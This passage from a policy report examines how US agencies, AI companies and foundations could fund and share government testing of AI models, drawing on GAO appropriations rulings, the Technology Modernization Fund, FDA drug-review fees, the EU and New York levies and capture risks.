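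That decision let the Consumer Product Safety Commission spend pandemic money on its inspector general, because someone had to check how the commission used the money. By the same reasoning, the Energy Department could probably pay to find out whether a model helps people build nuclear weapons, but it would struggle to justify paying to test for Chinese propaganda. Paying the general running costs of NIST's AI testing centre would be even harder to justify, since Congress already funds them in NIST's budget.

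Congress also controls the size of a programme by deciding how much to appropriate for it. The law forbids agencies to augment one another's appropriations, because the programme would then outgrow the level Congress chose. GAO's *Office of Management and Budget/General Services Administration* (2022) describes the two statutes that matter most here. One bans transfers between appropriation accounts unless a law specifically allows them. The other requires an agency to hand money it receives from outside to the Treasury unless a law allows the agency to keep it. An agency therefore needs permission from Congress both to give money to another agency and to keep money it receives.

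The yearly spending laws separately forbid "interagency financing of boards, commissions, councils, committees, or similar groups" unless Congress has specifically approved support from more than one agency. GAO noted in a ruling on the 1991 version that Congress had enacted the ban in the same form every year since 1982, and recent spending laws still contain it. A permanent statute in Title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Money and Finance*, lets an agency help pay for an interagency group on which it is represented, but the yearly ban narrows that permission considerably.

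The leading case concerned Federal Executive Boards, which bring together the heads of federal offices in a city. GAO's *Request for Opinion on Funding Federal Executive Boards With Interagency Fund Transfers* (1986) held that several agencies could not share a board's costs, although one agency could lawfully pay all of them. The Veterans Administration then read the ban as covering only cash. In a follow-up ruling, GAO said that the ban also covers non-cash support, and that Congress should name the funding sources if no single agency could pay the whole cost.

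NIST's testing centre is an office, not a board, so this ban shouldn't stop other agencies from buying its tests. But if the agencies set up a joint steering committee with its own paid staff, the ban would require one agency to pay for the committee unless a statute let them share the cost.

### One appropriation to the lead agency

Congress already pays for the centre through NIST's budget, which the appropriations committees approve. NIST can spend the money on permanent staff without repaying anyone. Nobody has to persuade five agencies to contribute, so free-riding isn't a problem.

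The weakness is that the funding depends on one line in one agency's budget. When Congress first gave the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million, it also cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12 per cent, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Representatives Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, and Jay Obernolte asked for another $10 million and didn't get it. The agencies that rely on the centre's findings can lobby for more money, but they can't cover a shortfall themselves. They also have less influence over the work than they would as paying customers.

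NIST's leaders can move some money within the agency. IFP estimates that about 70 per cent of the $1.1 billion account for NIST's laboratories is flexible, though every dollar moved to AI testing would come from other measurement work. IFP also suggests using the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments. The fund would suit the centre's one-off costs but not its payroll.

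### Buying tests from another agency

A reimbursable agreement is a contract under which one agency pays another for work. The Economy Act of 1932 gives agencies general authority to make these agreements without going back to Congress. The head of the buying agency must decide that the order is in the government's interest and that a private company couldn't do the work as cheaply or conveniently. The buyer pays in advance or afterwards and receives a defined service, such as an evaluation of whether a model can attack the control systems of power plants.

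The price must reflect "the actual cost of goods or services provided", so the seller can't build up a reserve from profits. GAO says the seller must charge its direct costs and may include some indirect ones, depending on what Congress wanted the programme to achieve. In a 1978 decision, GAO let one part of the Federal Aviation Administration include depreciation and interest in the fees it charged other parts for airport space, because Congress wanted the airports to support themselves.

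The test suite in the earlier example costs $2 million to build and $30,000 to run, so a buyer that pays only for the run leaves the lead agency with almost the whole cost. Charging each buyer for depreciation would be a sensible way to recover some of the construction cost. It is uncertain whether GAO would accept this for an AI testing centre, since Congress hasn't asked the centre to support itself.

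Buyers also have to specify what they want before their money expires. In 2004 the Defense Department sent money to GovWorks, an Interior Department office that bought goods for other agencies, for orders as vague as "equipment through the Pentagon IT Store". Defense didn't give the details until the next year, after the money had expired, and GovWorks used the money to sign contracts anyway. GAO's *Interagency Transactions* (2008) calls this "parking" and holds both agencies responsible. Even a precise order can fail if the seller takes too long. GovWorks took 17 months to buy ordinary laser printers, and GAO concluded that the purchase no longer met a need of the year for which Congress had provided the money.

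Leftover money causes a similar problem. In fiscal 1997 an Army personnel command paid another federal office $17.5 million for a computer system, but their agreement covered only the first of three phases, which cost $8.5 million. The Army wanted to spend the remaining $9 million on the second phase. GAO said it couldn't, because the original appropriation had expired and the second phase required a new agreement. An agency that plans three years of AI tests therefore can't safely send all the money in the first year and work out the details later, unless Congress made the money available for all three years.

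These cases arose under laws other than the Economy Act, which has its own deadline. If the seller hasn't done the work or signed a contract for it before the buyer's appropriation expires, the buyer must release the unused money. The safest order for an AI evaluation names the model or type of model, the abilities to be tested and the delivery date. A subscription to a shared response team should probably pay for a service that the agency receives during the year, such as staff on call and a set number of drills, because a deposit against a future emergency would look too much like parking.

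Offices within one department can share costs more easily. In fiscal 2015, the Treasury's management office served other Treasury offices before they had signed the relevant agreements. GAO found no violation, because a separate law let the department charge one account first and divide the cost later, and each account had enough money. A department with several offices that use AI could pool their testing this way before it tries to bring in outside agencies.

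### When a paying agency leaves

The National Vulnerability Database shows what can happen when a lead agency comes to depend on a partner's yearly payment. NIST runs the database, which security teams use to find and repair software flaws. In a process called enrichment, contractors add a severity score, a list of affected products and other details to each reported flaw.

CISA paid nearly $3.8 million towards the database in fiscal 2023, about half its funding, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). CISA did not renew the payment for 2024. The yearly agreement was made under NIST's founding statute, not the Economy Act, but it worked in much the same way, with CISA paying and NIST supplying the service.

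Enrichment almost stopped in February 2024. About 13,000 flaws were waiting by the start of June, and more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST's contract for the work ended in the same month that enrichment slowed, so CISA's departure was not the only cause. The contractor was ineligible for a renewal reserved for small businesses because a larger company had bought it. NIST's managers had known about that problem since July 2022, but didn't have a new contract until May 2024 or a fully trained team until November.

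The missing money worsened an existing problem. According to the inspector general, the division chief in charge of the database was unwilling to ask for more funds because of other priorities, and NIST's leaders did not move money to it until more than a month after the work had stopped. But the backlog kept growing after the funding returned, which points to other causes. To clear it by September 2024, as NIST had promised, analysts needed to process about 6,200 flaws a month. They have never processed more than 5,000 a month, and the number of new reports keeps rising. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw and limited the work to those that meet set criteria.

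CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024. The two agencies didn't coordinate, even though they used the same contractor, and they repeated each other's work at least 21,000 times by the end of 2025. The inspector general estimates that NIST directly wasted about $200,000, which is much less than the $3.8 million, but the estimate leaves out overhead and CISA's spending. NIST accepted the recommendation to coordinate, but its lawyers objected that the audit had overlooked NIST's legal duties and that CISA was the one duplicating work Congress had assigned to NIST.

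An AI testing centre that earned half its income from one agency would run the same risk. A multi-year contract would help, but federal law forbids agencies to commit money that Congress hasn't yet appropriated. A partner with a one-year budget therefore can't make a binding promise for the next year. It can still promise early notice if it plans to leave, which gives the lead agency time to find other money. The lead agency should pay its core staff from its own appropriation and use partners' payments for work it can stop.

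### The Technology Modernization Fund

A revolving fund keeps the money it receives and spends it again, whereas an ordinary agency must send its receipts to the Treasury. GAO's *Revolving Fund* describes this as a more "business-like" way to finance an activity. Because a revolving fund is an exception to the usual rules, Congress has to create it by law.

The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which advanced money to NIST's testing centre, is a revolving fund that Congress created in December 2017 to replace old government computer systems. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's property and purchasing agency, administers it under guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). An agency submits a proposal to a board whose seven voting members include the government's chief information officer and a CISA employee. If the board approves, the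 agency and GSA sign an agreement on how the agency will use and repay the money. The law caps the repayment period at five years unless OMB allows longer.

How much an agency must repay has changed three times:

| From | Terms for new projects |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Full repayment plus a fee, starting within one year and ending within five |
| 2021 | Full, partial or minimal repayment, without a fee |
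| February 2024 | At least half, unless GSA and OMB approve an exception |
| May 2025 | Full repayment preferred, with partial repayment possible for urgent security and modernization work |

OMB and GSA loosened the repayment terms in 2021, after Congress added $1 billion to the fund in a pandemic relief law. They said the requirement to repay in full had kept many agencies from applying. Two senators asked GAO whether the new terms were legal, and in July 2022 GAO ruled that OMB and GSA could accept less than the full amount but could never waive repayment entirely. The two agencies also had to keep the fund solvent without assuming Congress would refill it.

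Strict terms protect the fund but favour projects that will save their agency money. If the terms are lenient, projects with wider benefits can also qualify, but the fund gradually becomes a grant programme that Congress has to top up. Congress has not done so reliably. It took back $100 million in fiscal 2024, and both chambers' bills for fiscal 2027 would provide just $5 million, according to MeriTalk.

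GAO's July review, *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), is the best evidence on how the model has performed. By June 2025 the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 unclassified projects. Of these, 24 were expected to save a total of $1.06 billion, 37 were expected to save nothing and seven had been cancelled. Actual savings were $13.5 million, a little over 1 per cent of the expected total. The fund's programme office alone had cost $21.2 million by the end of 2024.

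That comparison is too harsh on the fund. Projects accounting for 98 per cent of the expected savings weren't due to finish producing them until fiscal 2027 or later. GSA also objects that GAO counted only reductions in spending, not costs that agencies avoided. And many projects were meant to improve security, which doesn't show up as savings.

But the forecasts look unreliable. Of the six completed projects that GAO could judge, two had met their savings targets or were on track to meet them. The other four fell short, saving $4.7 million against a forecast of about $55.5 million. Most of the shortfall came from the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which expected to save $48 million by replacing an old mainframe but saved nothing because moving to the new system cost more than planned. The Department of Veterans Affairs has since cut one forecast from $210 million to $35 million,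 which alone would reduce the total for all 24 projects from $1.06 billion to about $885 million.

A revolving fund for AI testing would have more trouble attracting paying customers than one for computer systems, because agencies could use its findings without paying for them. A revolving fund also would not extend its customers' deadlines for spending their money. GAO concluded that FEDLINK, a Library of Congress fund that buys database access for other agencies, could indefinitely keep fees it had earned for administration, but that customers' unused money for purchases still expired on its original date.

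### The $10 million for AI testing

In July 2024 the TMF awarded NIST $10 million for the AI Safety Institute to fund evaluation tools, tests of models and their safeguards, guidance and technical research. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) said that a central testing resource was meant to save the government "billions of dollars", but did not explain the figure.

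Legally, this money is an advance that NIST must repay at least in part. How much depends on NIST's agreement with GSA, but under the policy at the time, the minimum was $5 million unless GSA and OMB had approved an exception. IFP calls the money a loan, while Stevens called it a "one-time grant" and argued that AI safety needed steady appropriations instead.

The Technology Modernization Fund's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, shows that NIST has received the full $10 million and obligated $6,229,842 of it. An obligation is a legal commitment to spend, such as a signed contract, so about $3.8 million remained uncommitted. The page also lists a "repayment status" of 20 per cent but doesn't define the term. It could mean that NIST has repaid a fifth of what it owes, which would be $2 million if it must repay the whole award or $1 million if it must repay half.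 Either amount would fit the first of five equal yearly payments. It could also mean that NIST has to repay only a fifth of the award, or $2 million, in which case the page doesn't show how much it has paid.

A testing centre produces no savings of its own to repay a loan with. A department that replaces an old mainframe can repay the fund from its lower running costs, but if a testing centre warns the Department of Veterans Affairs against an unsafe AI system, any savings go to Veterans Affairs, and the centre has no right to a share. The fund's guidelines still require repayment, even if a project saves nothing.

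The obvious source of repayment is the centre's regular budget. Full repayment over five years would take $2 million a year, a fifth of its present $10 million appropriation, and repaying half would take a tenth. The centre would in effect be spending part of its future budgets early, which makes sense only if the early start produces something that remains useful for years.

NIST could try to recover the loan repayments from agencies that order tests. The actual-cost rule makes this difficult because the centre can't add a margin to pay off a debt, though it might be able to charge for depreciation on whatever the loan helped to build. NIST could also cover the repayments from elsewhere in its budget, but its other laboratories would then be paying for AI testing. It would be simplest for Congress to add the repayments to the centre's appropriation, but the loan would then have little advantage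 over appropriating the $10 million directly.

The loan gave the young institute a sum equal to its annual budget without a new vote in Congress, which is valuable for building something quickly. But it doesn't show that the TMF could regularly fund AI testing. The fund's purpose is to improve government technology, so NIST had to present the work largely as help for agencies that use AI. The fund's authority to make new investments was also due to expire at the end of September 2026.

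### Transferring unspent money

Agencies often reach the end of a year with money they haven't committed, and a law could let them send it to a common fund. The administration proposed this for the TMF in its fiscal 2027 budget, according to MeriTalk. Agencies could have transferred up to $100 million a year in unobligated money, with OMB's approval, and the fund would have received no new appropriation. The House and Senate bills both provide the $5 million in direct funding instead.

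Congress usually attaches conditions when it lets agencies transfer money. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* explains that a law may restrict how agencies use the transferred money, and that agencies must often notify the appropriations committees before or shortly after they move it. The head of the agency or department may also have to approve the transfer. The money keeps its original purpose unless the law changes it, so a transfer clause for AI testing would have to name AI testing as a permitted use.

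The Department of Agriculture took money from two of its research agencies to pay one contractor to help plan their move out of Washington. It notified Congress about one agency's money but not the other's. GAO found that the transfer it hadn't reported broke both the notification rule and the Antideficiency Act, the law against spending money that an agency doesn't lawfully have. A pool with six contributors would have to meet the notification rules for each contributor's money.

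Leftover money is also an unreliable source of income, because the total depends on how much agencies underspend, and those under the most financial pressure will have the least to give. A pool could use these transfers to buy computers in a good year, but it can't responsibly hire people on the assumption that agencies will underspend every year.

### Lending staff and computers

An agency that can't easily transfer money may be able to lend staff instead. Under a detail, a federal employee works temporarily for another agency, which may or may not repay the salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. IFP lists both among the ways to strengthen the centre at short notice, along with selling evaluations under the Economy Act. It says that together they wouldn't be enough even for its $26 million version.

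Free staff can augment an appropriation just as cash can. GAO ruled in 1985 that agencies generally may not lend employees without repayment, except for work that also serves the lending agency's own purposes or loans that have a negligible effect on the lender's budget. A CISA specialist who tests models for hacking ability at the centre would probably qualify, because the findings help CISA do its job, but a CISA accountant who keeps the centre's books probably wouldn't. If the loan is to a board or committee, the permanent statute described above, *31 USC 1346*, also applies and expressly covers the cost of detailed employees.

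A nuclear weapons specialist on loan to a testing centre already has the necessary clearance and may bring knowledge that the centre couldn't hire at any price. But the lending agency can take that person back, and is most likely to do so in a crisis, when the centre needs the help too. The agreement should therefore fix the length of the loan and specify who directs the employee's work in an emergency.

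Computing time is easier to lend, as the National AI Research Resource pilot showed on a large scale. The National Science Foundation launched the pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits. The partners contributed computing time, data, AI models and training, and researchers applied for what they needed. Nvidia valued its contribution at $30 million over two years, mostly for time on its own cloud service. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organization to run a permanent operations centre for the resource, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill to establish the resource in law.

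The partners kept their own machines, so the pilot could offer a wide range of equipment without raising the money to buy it. But a donor's valuation is a poor measure of a gift's value to the pool. Cloud credits priced at $30 million may cost the donor much less, and they are worth little to a laboratory that needs secure computers for an unreleased model. When contributors divide a bill, the lead agency should credit such gifts at what it would otherwise have spent on equipment that meets its needs. The agency will still need cash to pay the staff who run the tests.

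## Fees, levies and gifts from AI companies and foundations

AI companies can also help pay for public testing and incident response. They have far more money than any testing centre, and their products create the need for one. But a company that pays its examiner may gain influence over the result. Governments can reduce this risk by making payment compulsory, pooling every company's money, or placing a foundation between the donors and the agency.

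A compulsory fee is probably the best private source of money for permanent staff, because a company can't stop paying when it dislikes a finding. But AI companies can still bargain together over the law that sets the fee, as drug companies have over drug-review fees in the United States. Voluntary money is better suited to projects that can stop without much damage.

### Drug-review fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. Drug companies have paid for part of that work since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. The base revenue from these fees is about $1.52 billion for fiscal 2027, up from $1.43 billion in 2026, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Its article from the previous year, *FDA unveils FY 2026 user fee rates*,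 gives $1.36 billion for 2025.

Companies pay one fee when they apply for approval and another every year for products already approved. The FDA's fiscal 2026 Federal Register notice set the application fee at $4,682,003 if clinical data are required and half that if they aren't. The yearly fee was $442,213 per product. Application fees must bring in 20 per cent of the revenue and yearly fees 80 per cent.

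The FDA calculates its application fee from the total revenue it needs. If *R* is the year's revenue target and *N* is the expected number of full-fee applications, the fee is 0.2*R* / *N*. The fee can therefore fall while the total rises. In fiscal 2027 it fell by 1.7 per cent, to $4,600,753, even though base revenue rose by almost 6 per cent. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) suggests that a recovery in applications or recent staff cuts at the agency may explain the drop.

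Congress attached conditions to the FDA's drug fees to stop itself from using the fees as an excuse to cut public funding. Under section 736 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA must refund the fees if its ordinary appropriation for salaries and expenses falls below the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. The agency also has to keep spending a minimum amount of public money on drug review. These rules set a minimum for public funding, but they don't stop the agency from becoming dependent on fees as its work grows. Fees have paid for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's human drug programme in recent years.

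The choice of base year would matter even more for AI. If Congress tied a levy to the American testing centre's present appropriation of $10 million, it could meet the condition indefinitely while paying for little of the centre's work. A higher floor, such as half of the centre's budget, would be harder to meet but would keep the public as an equal funder.

Each version of the fee law lasts five years. Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022 (FDA, *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*). The current version expires on 30 September 2027.

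IFP budgets $84 million for an equipped centre, and NIST hopes to publish eight testing reports in 2027. Under a similar system, testing fees would cover a fifth of that budget, $16.8 million, or $2.1 million per model tested. If six companies shared the other $67.2 million equally, each would pay $11.2 million a year, which large developers could easily afford.

A drug company can't sell its product without the FDA's approval, whereas AI developers have given the American centre access by agreement. A charge of $2.1 million per test would give them a reason to offer fewer models. Unless the law makes testing compulsory, it would be better to collect the whole amount through the yearly fee.

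### Levies in Europe and New York

A more recent example is the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission charges the largest online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. The fee depends on each service's average number of monthly users in the EU, and the law caps a company's payment at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income in the previous year. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). At the cap, that sum would correspond to a net income of €22 billion.

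Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, objecting that the method put too much of the burden on profitable companies. Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* reports that loss-making rivals with many users paid nothing. An AI developer can also have hundreds of millions of users and pose serious risks while losing money, so a levy based on profit would not charge it.

The EU's General Court ruled for the companies on 10 September 2025, but on a narrower ground. The Commission had used a common method, based on data from outside firms, to count users, and had set it out in the decisions that billed each company. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court annulled the decisions but found no error in the duty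 to pay. The decisions would stay in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could correct the procedure, according to the court's press release, *Digital Services Act* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

The Commission therefore kept the money for the time being, but it had to redo its method nearly two years after sending the first bills. A legislature that wants an AI levy can reduce this risk by putting the formula in the law. It should also choose a measure that companies already report, such as revenue, because there is no agreed way to count the users of a model that other companies build into their products.

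New York has gone further and charged AI developers directly. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run it. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

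To fund the office, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* tells the department to charge the same large developers "pro rata shares" of all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A company counts as a large developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It must pay its share to develop or operate such a model in New York. If it pays late, the office can hold a hearing and charge it an amount equal to what it owes.

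The act sets no rate and doesn't define "pro rata", so the shares could be equal or depend on revenue or the number of models. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the law, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a report on the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua. If ten developers shared that sum equally, each would owe $1.04 million, or about 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold.

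Developers who train good models with less computing power could fall below the threshold and stop paying, so the state may eventually have to change the definition. The levy also covers only the cost of administering the act, mostly collecting and reviewing what companies submit. New York is paying for its testing laboratory another way.

### Voluntary industry pools

Companies can also pool money without a law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. That October, they and several philanthropists launched the Forum's AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million for grants to outside researchers. This is about as much as Congress gives the American testing centre in one year, but the fund has to spread it over several. Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first. The Forum has since taken over its management,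 which weakens the separation between the companies paying for the research and the researchers.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a larger pool to pay for assessments of the leading companies' models. Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The top companies' capital spending is between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay their auditors. Five companies paying a mid-range $30 million each would raise $150 million a year, well above IFP's estimate for an equipped public centre.

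The plan's most important feature is that the fund, rather than the company, would choose and pay the assessor. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set minimum standards for assessors, approve their methods and rotate assessors after a fixed period so that none became too close to a single developer. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

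This is a good design, but nothing in it makes companies join. Koivula and Tlaie compare it to the first German inspection association, which more than 20 business owners founded after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. Those owners all risked explosions in their own buildings. An AI developer would have more reason than they did to free-ride and spend the money on computers. It could also classify more of its capital spending as something other than general-purpose AI. A government would reduce both problems if it made the contribution compulsory and defined the spending it is based on.

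OpenAI's Daybreak fund for cyber defenders is much larger, at $1 billion, nearly 12 times IFP's yearly estimate for an equipped centre. Money for defenders can help hospitals, utilities and software projects protect themselves, so a public response team may have fewer incidents to handle. It doesn't replace public evaluation, because helping defenders doesn't show whether OpenAI's own models are safe. A government would also be unwise to cut its response budget because of one company's fund, which the government can't renew.

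Some companies give through a government-run pool, such as the Alignment Project, a research fund led by UK AISI. The government body can then choose the projects, though the companies still decide whether to give again.

### Gifts through a foundation

Agencies face limits on keeping outside money, which a nonprofit foundation avoids by holding donations in its own account and spending them on projects that help the agency. The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would create such a foundation for NIST. Lawmakers have introduced the bill in two successive Congresses, and IFP, which supports it, warns that it may not pass.

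Companies, philanthropies and others could give to the NIST Foundation to support units such as the AI testing centre. IFP expects the foundation to pay for large fellowship programmes and ambitious partnerships with industry, which need more flexibility than federal money allows. Fellowships could be especially useful because the centre struggles to match private salaries. The centre would still need appropriations for its core work.

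Gifts helped start New York's AI testing laboratory. In January 2026 the state announced a centre at Binghamton University with $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million in capital from the state university system, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. It opened in November as the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. It will use computers from Empire AI, a consortium with about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment, as ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) reports.

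More than 80 researchers will contribute to the centre. At the $342,000 a year that Egan and colleagues allow per person, 80 full-time staff would use up the $30 million gift in about 13 months. The centre can last longer if most of the researchers stay on their universities' payrolls, but then it depends on the universities being willing to spare them.

The centre is also supposed to help the state's new AI office review companies' safety plans, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The donors' money therefore supports part of a regulator's work, so it is important that they have no say over individual reviews. Secunda isn't an AI developer, but he chairs the board of Empire AI, which supplies the centre's computers. Limited access is a more immediate problem. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose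 publicly, so more donations would not let it test an unreleased model.

Routing companies' money through a foundation doesn't guarantee that the research will be independent of them. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended a $100 million trial of the health effects of moderate drinking. Alcohol companies had agreed to pay for most of it through the Foundation for the NIH, but they had still been in contact with the people who shaped the study. An internal review found that NIH staff had sought the companies' support before the agency opened the competition for the grant, and it questioned whether the trial could have detected harms such as cancer.

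The NIST Foundation would need a rule against such contacts. It could also bar the use of AI developers' gifts to fund tests of their own models, and publish every donation. A developer that wanted to help with evaluation could pay for general items such as fellowships or secure rooms, and the centre would decide how to use them.

### Does paying for the tests buy influence?

Even ordinary contracts create a risk of capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to judge. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. Many AI assessors are small, so losing one large client could threaten their survival.

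If an assessor earns $2 million a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, the report has an expected cost to the assessor of $800,000. That can affect the assessor's judgement even if nobody makes a threat. If the developer instead pays a levy into a common pot, and the fund or agency chooses the assessor, the developer can't take the $2 million away, so the expected cost falls to zero unless the developer can retaliate in some other way.

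A developer often has influence over its assessor apart from funding. If it gives access voluntarily, it can delay access to its next model or withhold the version without safeguards. An assessor may hope to work for the developer later, or may have worked there before and still own shares in it. A levy would not change this, so the law would also need to guarantee access, ban staff from testing companies in which they hold shares, and limit how soon they could take a job at a company they have tested. Political pressure on evaluators is a separate problem that no funding method removes.

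Evaluators have financial interests too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends standards for expert attack testing and protocols for auditing AI companies. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such services to developers and governments, and two of them are co-founders with equity in it. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research institute that co-published it, asked outside reviewers to check whether the conflict of interest had affected the method or recommendations. The recommendations may well be right, but evaluators shouldn't be the only people who decide how much evaluation a levy pays for.

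Drug-review fees are the best test of whether pooling company fees works. The FDA charges the same application fee whether it approves a drug or rejects it, so the agency earns no more by approving a particular product. Companies cannot choose their reviewers or withhold a fee because of an earlier rejection. In these respects, pooling answers the capture argument.

The industry has more influence when the law comes up for renewal, because the FDA negotiates its goals with companies beforehand. FDA's *FY 2023 – FY 2027 PDUFA Five-Year Financial Plan* refers to the resulting commitment letter, which sets out the agency's goals for the next five years, including deadlines for reviewing applications. Companies want fast answers because every month of delay costs them sales, and patients benefit from faster access to good drugs.

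Research on the effects of the FDA's industry fees is mixed. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005), by Berndt and colleagues, found that the fees had sped up approvals without significantly increasing the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn or receive a serious safety warning later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. The finding also doesn't prove that haste caused the problems, since difficult cases may take longer and carry more risk.

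The two results can both be true. Withdrawals are rare, so an average over all drugs could hide a problem among the few decisions that reviewers rushed. Together, the results suggest that pooled fees don't lead an agency to favour particular companies, but that an industry can use its payments to bargain for faster reviews, which may sometimes be less careful.

AI developers would have at least as much reason to want speed, because a model can become outdated within months. A levy law should therefore keep testing deadlines and methods out of any negotiation over fees. If the centre runs out of time, it should publish the result as incomplete, so that a missed deadline never counts as a pass.

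### When revenue or goodwill falls

Private funding can shrink because the industry is doing badly or because companies no longer want to help. The table compares how each would affect the main arrangements.

| Source | What determines the amount | If the industry's income falls | If companies turn hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug-review fees | Revenue target set under the law | Little change at first, since rates adjust | They must pay until the law expires |
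| EU platform fee | Supervision costs, capped by profit | Payments fall for companies at the cap | They must pay, but can sue |
| New York's AI levy | The office's costs | The same total, from fewer payers if some drop below the threshold | They must pay, but can sue |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | AI capital spending | Payments fall if spending does | They can leave |
| Gifts through a foundation | The donor's decision | Gifts probably fall | Gifts stop |

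The drug-review fees are the steadiest because four-fifths of the money comes from products already approved. If applications came in 30 per cent below the forecast, the FDA would lose only about 6 per cent of its fee revenue that year. It bases the forecast on a ten-year average, so one such year would lower the average by 3 per cent and barely change the next year's fee. The agency can add to the fees to maintain a reserve, but it may have to give some money back when it collects too much. For fiscal 2017 it cut the application fee by more than 14 per cent, to $2.04 million, because the law required it to credit the excess to the industry, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA Fees Forced Down For FY 2017 Due To Refund Provision*.

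An AI levy would have far fewer payers. If eight developers shared the cost equally and one dropped out, the others' bills would rise by 14 per cent. With four developers, they would rise by a third. The levy could lose payers if two large developers merged, or if a downturn pushed several below the revenue threshold at once. A cost-recovery levy would still be set to raise the full amount, but the remaining companies would fight it harder.

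Koivula and Tlaie see the link to capital spending as an advantage because the fund would grow with the industry. It would also shrink with the industry, and capital spending can fall faster than the need for testing. A developer that stops building data centres still has its existing models in use, and a company short of money may be tempted to cut its own safety work. The fund could slow the fall in contributions by charging on a five-year average of spending. If spending halved and stayed there, contributions would fall by 10 per cent of their original level each year for five years, instead of 50 per cent at once.

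Gifts are the least steady of the three sources. A donor can lose interest even when the industry is thriving, and a company is most likely to withdraw after an evaluator publishes something that embarrasses it. Donors can reduce this risk by paying the full amount in advance. A $30 million gift can then fund $6 million of work a year for five years, whereas a pledge of $6 million a year gives the donor a chance to withdraw before each payment.

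## Which agency does what in AI evaluation

Agencies that share the cost of evaluating AI models still have to divide the work. A nuclear weapons laboratory, a cybersecurity agency and a standards body can pay into the same fund and disagree about who tests a model first, who sees the results and who speaks to the developer. It makes most sense for a common centre to do the jobs every agency needs done the same way, such as getting access to models, while agencies keep the secret or specialist knowledge they already have. The United States divided the work roughly like this in 2024. In June 2026 it gave security agencies a larger role, but it still has no clear rule about whose findings count when officials want to hold back a model.

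### The tasks in an evaluation

An evaluation involves at least six tasks, and they don't all belong in the same place.

| Task | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access to the model | Common centre | The developer negotiates once and protects fewer copies |
| Building tests | Centre for the software, specialists for the questions | All tests can use the same software, but each field needs its own questions |
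| Supplying secret knowledge | Specialist agency | Secrecy rules limit who may see it |
| Running tests | Centre, or a secure laboratory if the test is classified | Engineers and computers are expensive to duplicate |
| Interpreting results | Specialist agency, with the centre checking the method | A score means little without knowledge of the threat |
| Acting on results | An agency with legal powers | A testing centre usually has none |

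The case for a common centre is clearest for access to unreleased models. If six agencies each asked for a model, the developer would have to negotiate six contracts and trust six sets of computers. The agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026 avoid this because CAISI holds the contract and evaluators from other agencies may join its tests.

Some tests also need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the government has to run the model on its own machines. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a larger American centre, cites an estimate that this would take 128 to 512 advanced chips. That is about 1 to 3 per cent of the number Meta used to train one of its Llama models, so the hardware is affordable. Securing it is harder because the machines would have to withstand an attack by a foreign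 state, and the proposal cites researchers who think no existing data centre could. That difficulty gives a government good reason to build only one such facility.

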